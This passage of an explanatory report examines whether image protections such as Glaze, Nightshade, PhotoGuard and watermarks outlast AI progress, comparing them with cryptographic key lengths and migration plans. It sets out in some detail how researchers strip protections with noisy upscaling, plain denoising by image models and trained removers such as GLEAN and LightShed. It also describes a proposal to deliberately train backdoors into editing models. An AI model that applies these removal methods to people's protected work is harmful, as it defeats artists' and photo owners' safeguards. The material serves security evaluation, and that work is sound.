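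This is good news for researchers, but the website still has to deal with the fake accounts. A break doesn't always advance AI either. Yahoo's puzzle came with no proof that a program that passed it could read other kinds of distorted text. A bot operator can also pay people to solve the puzzles, which gets past the test without any new program.

The researchers didn't promise that the gap between people and programs would last. They wrote that many people in AI expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually, and that stating a problem precisely and publicly could speed this up. Designers who now look for a "cognitive gap" between people and AI agents are taking a bigger risk if they rely on that gap to last.

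While people still solve the puzzles more often than programs do, a website can widen the gap by asking for several in a row. If the best program passes 10% of the time, a second puzzle cuts its chances to 1%. This works less well as programs improve, and not at all once they do as well as people. Against a program as good as Mori and Malik's, ten puzzles in a row would cut the success rate to about 11%, but a person who gets each one right 95% of the time would pass all ten only 60% of the time.

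### A secret and a safety margin

Von Ahn and colleagues ruled out tests that depend on secret material. They imagine a test that asks whether a paragraph makes sense, with the real paragraphs taken from a secret book. Anyone who got hold of the book could pass without improving AI. Modern cryptographers also publish their methods so that others can attack them, and keep only a key secret. A random 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and skill at interpreting pictures doesn't help anyone guess it. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try and adds almost no work for the user.

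Users of a method based on factoring can move from 1,024-bit numbers to 2,048-bit ones if they think the shorter ones are getting too easy to factor. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that AI problems have no similar parameter for adjusting their difficulty. There is also little room to strengthen protective perturbations, because people start to notice them.

A more basic problem for artists is that a published painting has to be visible to everyone, including the person who will feed it to a model, so they can't restrict it to people with a secret key, as encryption does with a message. A key may be more useful for a watermark, since only the detector needs it to find the hidden pattern.

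Cryptographers also plan to retire their methods. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, set out a draft plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to replace the methods that a large quantum computer could break. They expect this to be the largest such change so far, but engineers have already lengthened keys and phased out insecure algorithms in several smaller ones. NIST would deprecate the weaker versions of two older digital signature methods after 2030 and disallow all versions after 2035, according to the schedule reproduced by NAESB, a standards board for the North American energy industry. The plan was still a draft in mid-2026, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting.

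These dates have to be early because replacement is slow. Moody and colleagues say that a new standard has historically taken 10 to 20 years to reach full use. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems with long-term secrets need to switch even sooner than others. The usual form of this argument is Mosca's inequality, which says that data is at risk if

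x + y > z,

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to migrate to a new method, and z the number of years until someone breaks the old one. People go on encrypting data with the old method until the migration ends, and whatever they encrypt on the last day has to stay secret for another x years. Meanwhile a spy can store the encrypted data and wait, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". If hospital records must stay private for 25 years and the migration takes 10, the old method has to hold for 35.

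For a single image that is already public, it makes more sense to leave out y and ask whether x alone is greater than z. The owner can never replace the copies that other people have saved, so y is infinite, and the full inequality puts the image at risk however late the break comes. An artist who needs only three years of protection would then count as at risk even if the break came in year five, when it would no longer matter. A painting that needs thirty years of protection is still at risk under the simpler test if the protection lasts fifteen months.

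Encryption can also be a release-once safeguard. Once a spy has copied an encrypted file, the owner can't re-encrypt that copy, so it has to pass the same test. Cryptographers accept this because they expect z to be very large, and they choose long keys to make it larger.

### Developers who keep the weakness on purpose

Salman and colleagues, who made PhotoGuard, suggest that z could also be large for images if developers cooperated. A developer would offer a service that adds protective perturbations to people's photographs. It would then train its next model to treat those perturbations as backdoors, patterns that trigger a particular response, so that the new model would fail to edit photographs protected earlier.

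This would remove the uncertainty about whether a perturbation made for one model also works on the next. It would also help with commercial image editors, because the developer has access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Nasery and colleagues note that tools like PhotoGuard need that access and that companies often keep the weights private.

Salman and colleagues argue that the incentives differ from those in face recognition, where the company training the model wants to defeat the protection. In their scheme, the same company makes both the model and the protection. But this helps only if the company wants the protection to work, and a company that sells image editing gains little from a model that won't edit some of its customers' pictures. Salman and colleagues write that policy should "encourage—or compel" developers to take part.

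The rule would also have to reach nearly every developer. If nine out of ten companies kept the backdoor, an impersonator could use the tenth company's model. People who run an open model on their own computers can also retrain it, which might remove the backdoor. Cooperation among developers would work better against casual misuse, since someone faking a photograph as a joke may not look beyond the most popular editor.

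A company that is willing to cooperate may not need the weakness. Its servers could check each uploaded picture for an ordinary "do not edit" mark and refuse to edit any that have one. The backdoor has an advantage mainly in open models, which people can run without going through a company's server. Both protections last as long as developers keep to the agreement, so a regulator could extend their lifetime in a way that improving the perturbation could not.

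### What AI did to cryptography in 2026

Cryptography is the best evidence that people can build safeguards on something AI doesn't easily overcome, but in 2026 AI systems made rapid progress against the kind of assumption cryptography depends on.

Some of that progress was in pure theory. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, that refuted two well-known hypotheses about how hard certain problems are. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The new algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

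The practical effect is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1.6% less than n², and this leaves out constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. Internet encryption doesn't depend on these hypotheses. But the evidence for them was the same kind cryptographers rely on, namely that many capable people had tried for decades and failed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried similar approaches without success. By November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had found a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and used the same approach to disprove a related hypothesis that the first paper had not disproved.

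Alman and Vassilevska Williams welcomed the result. "The hypotheses were made to be tested," they write, and because theorists had linked so many problems to these two, one new algorithm sped up many others. Researchers benefit from this, much as von Ahn and colleagues promised they would from a broken CAPTCHA. People who use deployed cryptography have much less reason to welcome a break in it.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The affected cryptography, like the first version of Glaze, may therefore have been unsound from the day it came out, without anyone having publicly shown it. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and withheld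 their methods.

They also didn't name the affected algorithms. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had already tried to work them out from advice that the National Security Agency (NSA) published on December 2. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for secure connections, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already favored the alternatives that Valsorda treated as a clue.

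The newer post-quantum standards have held up so far. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings don't affect these standards, and NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its standards. Valsorda also took some comfort from a separate result that Anthropic had published a few days earlier on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the standards. He considered the result completely theoretical, and reasoned that if the AI companies had been attacking the standards and this was the best they could find, that was a good sign.

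It is a good sign, but it covers only a short period of attacks by AI systems that are still improving. Resistance to quantum computers also doesn't guarantee resistance to AI. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another signature method designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST's statement contains no technical details and that, as he understands it, the people who know about the undisclosed findings are sworn to secrecy. People trust cryptography in large part because it is open to scrutiny, but for now the public has to take this judgment largely on faith.

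The events of 2026 also count against the idea that an assumption gets safer with age. Decades of failed attempts by people became weaker evidence once AI systems could try too. NIST now wants cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections and has told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their switch, so the retirement dates in the 2024 draft may have been too late.

Besides harder problems, cryptographers had a way to replace them. NIST had published three post-quantum standards by late 2024, before anyone urgently needed them. One of the three uses hash functions instead of lattices, so a single mathematical discovery is less likely to defeat them all. Moody and colleagues expected NIST to choose further alternatives. When Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses, the migration was already planned and could therefore move from several years away to the first half of 2027. Hurst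 wants engineers to make sure they can change algorithms again without an outage. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, similarly describes this agility as the real measure of readiness, ahead of confidence in any one algorithm.

The owner of a website could copy much of this by testing a new puzzle or filter before the old one fails. But even in cryptography, replacing a method protects only what people send afterwards. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Moving faster won't protect traffic that a spy has already recorded if it relied on one of the weak methods.

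## Do newer image models undo protections without being aimed at them?

Someone who has saved a protected photograph may only have to wait for the next image model to undo the protection, even if nobody designed that model to do so. Researchers have tested this by feeding protected pictures to later models, first in face recognition and more recently in image generation. Later models often undo the protection, but a model's design seems to matter more than its age.

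### Face recognition models in 2020 and 2021

Before Glaze, the University of Chicago group made Fawkes to keep face recognition models from learning people's faces. The hard part was making the protection work against models the group had never seen. According to *Fawkes* (2020), an earlier way of poisoning training data carried over from one model to another only 30% of the time. Version 0.3 came out in July 2020 and reached 500,000 downloads by April 2021, when version 1.0 came out.

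Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both versions, along with LowKey, on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, the tool perturbed about 70% of one celebrity's pictures, which were treated as posted online, and left everyone else's alone. The model then tried to identify that person in their remaining, unaltered pictures by finding the most similar face among the posted ones. The researchers repeated this for 20 celebrities and averaged the error rates. The tools worked well against WebFace, an older model, which failed to recognize protected people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

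Fawkes 0.3 had little effect on any model except WebFace, which its makers had used to compute the perturbations. It failed even on models that already existed when it came out, so progress in AI can't explain the failure. The makers used a different model, Celeb1M, for version 1.0. The new version worked every time on Celeb1M and also worked on three other established models, but it didn't protect users against MagFace, which had already been out for a month when version 1.0 was released.

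Switching to the new version also did little to protect people who had used the old one. When half of a person's pictures carried the old perturbation and half the new one, Celeb1M made errors only 6% of the time, because it could match new photographs against the badly protected half. Even a single unprotected picture online greatly weakened the protection.

LowKey did better, failing only on the version of CLIP adapted to faces, which made errors 16% of the time. But a company choosing the most accurate model would have picked MagFace, which recognized 96.6% of ordinary pictures, compared with about 92% for the adapted CLIP, and LowKey would have kept working. Ordinary retraining on faces also removed most of CLIP's resistance to LowKey. The researchers restored it by blending the retrained model's weights with the original ones. They showed that a company could use MagFace for most pictures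 and the more robust model only when MagFace was unsure, with no loss of accuracy. A company would probably do this only if it suspected that some of its pictures were protected.

To cover a longer period, the researchers tested programs that name the object in a picture. They computed perturbations against four models available in 2015 and tried the same altered pictures on 14 later ones. A model from December 2015 named the right object in 76% of the original pictures but only 8% of the altered ones. For the newest model, from October 2020, the figures were 83% and 57%. The drop in accuracy caused by the perturbations had therefore shrunk from 68 percentage points to 26 in five years. The decline was uneven, since one model from 2018 resisted the perturbations better than any of the five that followed it in 2019 and early 2020.

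Developers of new protections don't always test them against recent models. *AuraMask* (2026) compares a new set of photo filters with Fawkes and LowKey, but the face recognition models it names (ArcFace, VGGFace2 and FaceNet) all date from 2018 or earlier. A filter that works against those three could still fail against the models a company would use today.

### Asking an ordinary model to denoise a picture

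Image generators can also defeat a protection by producing a new copy of a picture without the protective pattern. Pleimling and colleagues tested this with five general image models that generate a new picture from an existing one and a written instruction. Nobody had trained these models to remove protections. The researchers didn't adapt them either, and used instructions as plain as "Denoise the image".

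Four of the models are latent diffusion models, the kind that PhotoGuard targets. Given such a request, these models add some random noise to the compressed picture, then remove noise step by step while following the instruction. The added noise drowns out much of the protective pattern. The models fill the detail back in using what they learned from ordinary pictures, which don't contain the pattern. More noise removes more of the protection but also changes more of the picture. At three increasing noise levels, for example, one watermark remained detectable in 98%, 26% and 0.2% of pictures. The fifth model, the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o, works differently, and OpenAI has not published its design.

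The researchers ran eight case studies on six protections. Three of these, PRC, VINE and Tree-Ring, are watermarks. UnGANable is designed to protect photographs of faces from deepfake programs. Such a program must find an internal code that reproduces a face before it can alter the face convincingly, and UnGANable tries to stop it from finding that code. Mist makes art harder to imitate. SIREN marks an artist's pictures so that the mark should reappear in the output of any model trained on them.

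The table shows how the four diffusion models did against the first four protections. A face counts as recovered if the deepfake program reproduces it well enough for face recognition software to match it to the right person. The figures for PRC and VINE are the share of marked pictures that a detector catches when it is set to flag almost no unmarked ones (the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate). SIREN's detector applies a similarly strict test.

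| Model | Year | Size (billions of weights) | UnGANable: faces recovered | PRC: marks detected | VINE: marks detected | SIREN: marks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 0.9 | 63% | 88% | 99% | 15% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 6.6 | 64% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 2 | 78% | 26% | 82% | 0.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 2024 | 12 | 76% | 26% | 88% | 2% |

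All three later models were better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 at undoing every protection, though sometimes only slightly. For Mist, the researchers used FLUX to clean 19 protected copies of Van Gogh paintings, trained an image generator on the results and had it produce 1,000 pictures. A separate program then ranked 40 possible styles for each picture. Van Gogh's style was in the top three for 1.3% of the pictures when the generator was trained on the protected copies, and for 74.6% when FLUX had cleaned the copies first. INSIGHT, an attack designed for this kind of protection, reached 48.2%. But even after FLUX's cleaning, Van Gogh's style ranked first for only 4.1% of the pictures, and the comparison included no unprotected paintings, so it is hard to tell how much of the style FLUX restored.

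GPT-4o's image model was stronger still, at least on the PRC watermark. FLUX had left the mark detectable in 129 of 500 pictures. The researchers gave GPT-4o the 100 of these with the clearest marks, and it removed the mark from all but one. They also used GPT-4o to clean Mist-protected photographs of cats and trained a generator on the results. Fifteen people then compared the generator's output with pictures based on photographs that had never been protected. In more than 80% of the pairs, participants judged the picture based on GPT-4o's versions the better depiction of a cat. GPT-4o also did better than noisy upscaling and LightShed, two attacks built to remove such protections.

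The team spent about $73 on all its work with GPT-4o. The main obstacle was OpenAI's filter, which rejected 9 of 100 harmless pictures in the Tree-Ring tests.

### Where newer models did no better

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that larger and more advanced models are better at removing protections. Their results support this when the three later models are compared with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but much less when those three are compared with each other. SDXL is older and smaller than FLUX, yet it erased the PRC mark completely and removed more of the VINE marks. Stable Diffusion 3 has a sixth as many weights as FLUX but recovered slightly more faces than FLUX did.

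SDXL may have an advantage because it changes pictures more, but that can't be the whole explanation. On the PRC pictures, its average squared error per pixel was about two and a half times FLUX's. Stable Diffusion 1.5 changed the pictures even more than SDXL but left 88% of the marks detectable.

The trend for UnGANable is weaker than it looks in the table. Smoothing, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbors, recovered 63% of the faces, as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so most of the protection's failures didn't require an image generator. Stable Diffusion 3's 78% was its best result from eight differently worded instructions, and its average was 69%. With no instruction, Stable Diffusion 1.5 recovered 66% of the faces and Stable Diffusion 3 recovered 71%, so two years of progress made only a modest difference.

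The VINE watermark mostly survived the image models. Its makers had put it in the broad, gradual variations of a picture because editing and denoising tend to remove fine detail, and FLUX left 88% of the marks detectable. But the pattern was concentrated near the edges. When the researchers cropped 0.7% of each picture, at most about two pixels from each side, and enlarged it back to its original size, the detector found only 6.6% of the marks. The Tree-Ring watermark also held up fairly well against general models. GPT-4o left 68% of its marks detectable, while a purpose-built attack that included a 10% crop left 18%.

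The researchers then tried to build protections that would survive their own method. For UnGANable, they took 17 photographs from which they had removed the protection and recomputed the perturbations with SDXL's denoising included in the calculation, so that each step could make up for whatever the denoiser had just erased. But the calculation stopped improving after about four steps, and the new protection survived removal on only three of the 17 photographs. The researchers also retrained SIREN's marking program with FLUX's denoising included, but the program failed to learn a usable mark, and the detection rate fell from 99% to zero.

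These failures show that the obvious fix doesn't work well, at least in the form the researchers tried, but another fix might still work. The researchers tested one denoiser with each protection, and both times the calculation broke down before it produced a strong protection they could test. They still see some promise in VINE's approach if someone can spread the pattern more evenly across the picture.

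### Why perturbations transfer poorly between designs

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) help explain why a newer model only sometimes undoes a protection. They computed six kinds of protective perturbation, including PhotoGuard's and Mist's, against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on 2,100 edits. For each edit, they compared the editor's output from the protected picture with its output from the unprotected original. If the two were close, the protection had failed.

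The first newer model tested was Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has much the same design as version 1.5. All six protections disrupted its edits about as badly as they had on the older version, so a newer version isn't enough by itself to defeat a protection. On a standard similarity scale, where a higher score means that the protection disrupted the edits less, PhotoGuard scored 14.7 on the old version and 14.2 on the new one.

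Changing the network's design weakened protections much more. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 use a network called a U-Net, which relies heavily on combining each part of a picture with its neighbors. FLUX uses a transformer, which divides the picture into patches and compares every patch with all the others. A perturbation computed through the U-Net's weights mostly acts as faint noise in the transformer.

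Zhao and colleagues built EditorClean by training a version of FLUX to remove ordinary random noise, using about 2,000 public pictures. None of these pictures were protected, but EditorClean still removed most of the effect of all six protections. For one of them, AdvPaint, cleaning raised the similarity score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 13.8 to 19.4. Unprotected pictures cleaned the same way scored 19.6, so almost all of the remaining difference from uncleaned, unprotected pictures came from the cleaning itself. Pictures protected with PhotoGuard reached only 17.5, which suggests that some of its effect survived.

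When a protection fails to transfer to a new model, the damage is greater if that model generates images than if it only recognizes them. If a perturbation fails to fool a face recognition model, the model identifies the person, but the perturbation stays in the file and may still work on another model. An image generator returns a new file, often without the perturbation. The user can then edit that file with any tool, including the one the protection was built to stop.

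The two models can even belong to the same family of designs. The researchers recomputed three of the protections against Step1X-Edit, a transformer-based image editor. The protections badly distorted its edits, as they had on Stable Diffusion. But EditorClean, which uses a different transformer, cut one standard measure of the distortion by more than half.

The most direct evidence that protections become obsolete comes from a smaller test. The researchers took pictures with perturbations computed against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gave them, without cleaning them first, to five current editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro. All five edited them about as well as unprotected pictures. The researchers reported example pictures instead of scores, so the test can't show how often a protection might still interfere with an edit. But these are the tools an ordinary user would probably try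 first.

### Protections rebuilt for newer editors

Makers of protections can use an old method to compute new perturbations against a newer model, but this doesn't always work. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, recomputed PhotoGuard's perturbations for FLUX Kontext, a transformer-based editor. On portraits, the share of successful edits fell only from 82% to 78%, and on full-body photographs it didn't fall at all. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, had more success with the same method on FLUX.2, where successful edits on one set of tasks fell from 79% to 10%. But the perturbations were strong enough to noticeably alter the protected pictures.

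New editors can also remain without a suitable protection for months. FLUX Kontext came out in June 2025. *DeContext as Defense* (2025) introduced a protection for this kind of editor in December, and noted that the robustness of such models was still "largely unexamined". Abdel Magid and colleagues knew of no other protection designed specifically for these editors before their own. Between June and December, anyone who posted a photograph had to rely on methods developed for older models.

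The newest methods target how these editors use a picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues compute a perturbation that makes the editor copy the photograph instead of changing it. On full-body photographs, this cut FLUX Kontext's success rate from 82% to 5%. Their program, like PhotoGuard, needs access to the editor's weights, and they didn't test whether the protection survives compression or deliberate cleaning.

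Grebe and colleagues tested how well their own protection, VETO, works on related models. They computed it against a compressed version of FLUX.2, where it cut successful edits from 81% to 3%. On four variants, including a smaller model from the same family, successful edits stayed between 1% and 6%. A protection may therefore still work after minor updates to a model and on retrained copies of it. To protect a picture against a second, unrelated editor, the researchers had to include that editor in the calculation.

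Ordinary handling of a picture, especially cropping and JPEG compression, can weaken VETO too. The researchers recovered much of the protection by computing it over many randomly altered copies of the picture, but purification remained a more serious problem. *BlurGuard* (2025) presents a protection designed with purification in mind for newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. It scores the protection by its worst result after seven purification methods, which is a better guide to how a protection will fare after publication than a test on untouched files. BlurGuard beat earlier protections on nearly every measure.

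### Protections for recorded voices

Voice protections have some of the same problems. AntiFake alters a recording so that voice-cloning software fails to imitate the speaker. *De-AntiFake* (2025) reports that existing purification tools could already partly undo this protection. After one tool cleaned the recordings, speaker recognition software accepted 45.1% of the clones as the real person. A purifier designed for protected speech did better, and in tests reported in *TTS-Guard* (2026), that purifier reduced AntiFake's effective protection rate from 97% to 41%. Because the recordings were cleaned before the voices were cloned, these tests don't show whether newer cloning software would overcome AntiFake without that step.

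### How much the user has to intend

In the clearest cases, a newer model gets past a protection without the user needing to know it exists. A company that adopted MagFace in 2021 for its accuracy would also have got past Fawkes 1.0. Someone who asks a current image editor to move a kitten indoors can get a normal result even if the picture was protected against Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Pleimling and colleagues' method requires a little more intent, because the user chooses to denoise the picture. But the user doesn't have to know which protection the picture carries, and the model needs no special training. When Pleimling and colleagues left the instruction blank, SDXL still erased nearly all the PRC marks and all the SIREN marks, while FLUX left 42% of the PRC marks and 47% of the SIREN marks detectable. Someone who uses an image model just to sharpen a picture could therefore erase a mark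 by accident. How often this happens is unclear, because the researchers chose the noise level with removal in mind.

EditorClean and the voice purifiers draw on general progress in AI, but they still take deliberate effort. Someone first has to adapt a model, and then anyone who wants to remove a protection has to run the protected file through it. VINE, by contrast, is vulnerable to cropping, which people do all the time without AI.

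A ban on deliberately removing protections might deter someone who would otherwise use EditorClean, much as a Nightshade mark might serve as a legal notice. But it wouldn't stop a user whose ordinary editor is unaffected by the protection. To stop that person, the picture's owner would need a rule against the edit itself, or an editing service that refuses to make it.

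## Can updates to image protections keep up with purpose-built attacks?

The makers of a protection can study a new attack and release a version that resists it. The Glaze team did this in June 2024, on the same day it replied to Hönig and colleagues. Researchers have since built two attacks by training on pictures made with the team's tools, and the team has not announced an update against either. Even a fast update does not protect the pictures that artists have already posted.

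### How Glaze and Nightshade work

Glaze changes a picture so that its features move toward those of another style. As Hönig and colleagues describe it, the program starts with a list of 50 styles and uses CLIP to measure how far each one is from the artist's work. It then picks one at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance, which leaves about a dozen candidates. An image generator redraws the artwork in the chosen style. The artist never publishes this redrawn version, which only supplies the target for the change δ that solves

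minimize ‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0),

where E is the generator's encoder, x the original artwork and t the redrawn version. LPIPS is a measure of how different two pictures look to people. Changes carry no penalty until they reach the visibility limit p, and α sets how heavy the penalty is after that. PhotoGuard runs a similar search, but it aims at a plain gray image and limits each pixel value separately.

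The University of Chicago gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that a model might see as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock.

Nightshade targets objects instead of an artist's style. Image generators learn what words mean from captioned pictures. Nightshade can alter a picture of a cow so that its features resemble those of a handbag, while people still see a cow and the caption remains correct. In the developers' example, reported by MediaNama (2024), someone who asks a model trained on such pictures for a cow flying in space gets a floating handbag.

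Poisoning a model takes few pictures. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports a success rate of 70% to 80% with 50 poisoned pictures and more than 84% with 200. Putting wrong captions on ordinary pictures required over five times as many pictures to work well. A small number is enough because the poisoned pictures only have to compete with unpoisoned pictures of the same object, which are a small part of the training data.

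Nightshade doesn't hide an artist's style, so the Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* (2024) advises artists at risk of mimicry to apply Nightshade first and then Glaze.

### Glaze's first thirteen months

Thacker (2023) reported in *Glaze protects artists' images from 'unethical AI models'* that the test version of Glaze came out on 16 March 2023 and Glaze 1.0 on 28 June, a little over three months later. Version 1.0 made the changes less visible, especially on comics and other art with flat colors. According to Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024), version 1.1.1 came out on 10 February 2024 and fixed a bug that left too many visible marks. Version 2.0 followed 65 days later, on 15 April.

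Most of these updates made Glaze more pleasant to use. The test version could take an hour to process one picture at its highest quality setting, and artists disliked the visible marks. Version 2.0 also promised "significantly" greater robustness against three versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly for smooth styles such as anime, according to CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0*. Smooth styles had been a known weak spot from the start. In March 2023, the developers told artists who worked in them to use a stronger setting because attackers could remove the protection more easily.

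### The attack of June 2024

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Anti-DreamBooth is designed to prevent fake pictures of people, but it also hinders style mimicry. They protected 18 pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists at the strongest setting, and tried four ways to remove the protection. They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the resulting pictures and used it to generate ten new images in each artist's style, such as an astronaut riding a horse.

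Five people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each image from a model trained on cleaned art with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. They judged which image looked better and, separately, which was closer to the artist's style. They would prefer the image based on cleaned art about half the time if cleaning removed the protection completely, and almost never if the protection worked perfectly.

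| Protection | Style: no cleaning | Style: noisy upscaling | Style: best of four | Quality: no cleaning | Quality: noisy upscaling | Quality: best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze 1.1.1 | 31% | 42% | 51% | 22% | 39% | 57% |
| Mist | 19% | 44% | 53% | 9% | 43% | 62% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 22% | 44% | 52% | 12% | 45% | 57% |

Noisy upscaling was the best single method, and it differed only slightly from one the Glaze team had already tested. The earlier method compressed a picture as a JPEG and then enlarged it with an AI model, and the team had found that Glaze still protected the picture afterward. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the enlarging model exaggerated the flaws left by compression. The model's developers had trained it on pictures with random noise, so the researchers added noise instead of compressing.

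In the "best of four" figures, the forger gets four attempts and the comparison model gets one. The figures show what a persistent forger could achieve, but not that cleaned art is better training material than the original.

Glaze did worse than expected even without any cleaning. Based on its makers' evaluation, people should have preferred the mimicry at most 10% of the time, but they preferred it 31% of the time on style. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in how the two teams trained the generator. The Glaze team's training program also produced poorer copies of unprotected art, possibly because it used an older version of Stable Diffusion than the team's paper stated. A forger could therefore weaken Glaze unintentionally by choosing a different popular training program.

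The study's sample of ten artists is small, and its judges weren't artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached didn't want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. The researchers reply that ordinary people are the potential customers, so an artist can still lose work to a copy that satisfies them. They also tried noisy upscaling on Glaze 2.0 and reported almost perfect mimicry, but only with example images from one artist who draws in a cartoon style.

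### The Glaze team's objections

The Glaze Project acknowledged that the attack significantly affected Glaze's first version and had some effect on 2.0. The attackers had shared their results with the team before publishing them, so the team could release version 2.1 with its reply, about two months after 2.0. The team described the changes as "short term tweaks" and said it was planning a stronger update.

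The team also objected that the attack works unevenly and damages pictures. Noisy upscaling replaces many of the original pixels with ones predicted by a model, so the more of Glaze it removes, the more of the artist's detail it loses. This matters little for a cartoon with flat colors, but the team found that it matters much more for faces, high-contrast pictures and heavily textured paintings.

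The figures for individual artists support the objection about unevenness. After noisy upscaling of Glaze-protected art, the share of style judgments that favored the mimicry ranged from 30% for one contemporary artist to 58% for another. For quality, the range was 12% to 56%. But the artist with the lowest scores on both was also hard to copy from unprotected art, so Glaze may account for only part of those low scores.

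The objection about quality is weaker. A forger wants good new images, so damage to the cleaned training pictures matters only if it carries over to the new ones. When people judged the new images on quality alone, they still chose the mimicry of Glaze-protected art 39% of the time. The sample pictures that the Glaze team used to support its objection initially came from its own version of the attack. After receiving the original code, the team acknowledged that it produced better images.

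Uneven protection would be more useful if artists knew how well it worked on their own pictures. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, developed a way to estimate this before an artist posts a picture. They tested six protections, not including Glaze, on 300 artworks and found that pictures that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. They set a threshold at which about half of the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. When every picture got the same method and strength, 18% of the artworks fell below the threshold, including 48% of the quarter that were hardest to protect. Their program, PATINA, chooses a method and strength for each picture, which cut these figures to 4% and 3% without making the changes to the pictures more visible on average.

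But these figures assume that the forger doesn't clean the pictures first. When the forger uses strong purification, Kang and colleagues found that no choice of method and strength protects many artworks. PATINA can then only show artists which pictures are at risk. This helps them decide what to post, but as before Glaze, they must either risk imitation or keep those pictures offline.

### Attacks that learn from the tool itself

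As with the tools for face photographs, an attacker can run ordinary pictures through Glaze or Nightshade to get before-and-after pairs. Subtracting each original from its protected version gives the pattern the tool added. With thousands of these patterns, the attacker can train a network to find the pattern in a protected picture without seeing the original. Keeping the code secret doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs only the tool's inputs and outputs.

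In *GLEAN*, Kim and Woo (2024) trained a small network to estimate the protective pattern that Glaze adds to a picture and subtract it. They made 120,000 protected pictures and used 100,000 of them for training. They tested several versions of Glaze, including 2.1, which had come out about three months earlier.

Glaze's pattern is different on every artwork, which the University of Chicago presents as an obstacle to attackers but Kim and Woo see as a vulnerability. Because the program calculates the pattern from the picture, a network can learn to predict it. The random choice of target style adds little uncertainty, since an attacker can generate examples with all of the dozen or so candidate styles.

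Twenty volunteers compared imitations of Doré, Rembrandt and Van Gogh. They preferred imitations based on the original art 41% to 51% of the time, those based on art cleaned of Glaze 36% to 43%, and those based on art that still had Glaze 9% to 20%. This is only modest evidence against Glaze 2.1, because the survey was small, the results don't separate 2.1 from older versions, and Glaze's makers already say it works poorly for famous styles that a generator has learned before.

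Glaze slowed the researchers down. It had no version that could process pictures automatically on a server, and they estimated that protecting a large collection of human paintings would take four to seven months on one graphics card, so they used small AI-generated pictures instead. A slow tool therefore gives some protection against this kind of attack, but artists want a fast one, and a faster tool also helps attackers produce examples.

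In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to both Glaze and Nightshade. They announced their attack in June 2025, twelve months after Glaze 2.1 and seventeen months after the first release of Nightshade. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how the attack works. A network suppresses the content of a picture and reconstructs whatever protective pattern it finds. For an unprotected picture, the reconstruction should be almost blank. If the reconstruction's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are, exceeds a low threshold, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern.

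In tests, LightShed caught 99.98% of Nightshade-protected pictures without flagging any clean ones, so about one poisoned picture in 5,000 gets through. If it takes about 100 poisoned pictures to corrupt a model's concept of a cow, artists would have to publish around 500,000 of them for enough to reach the model.

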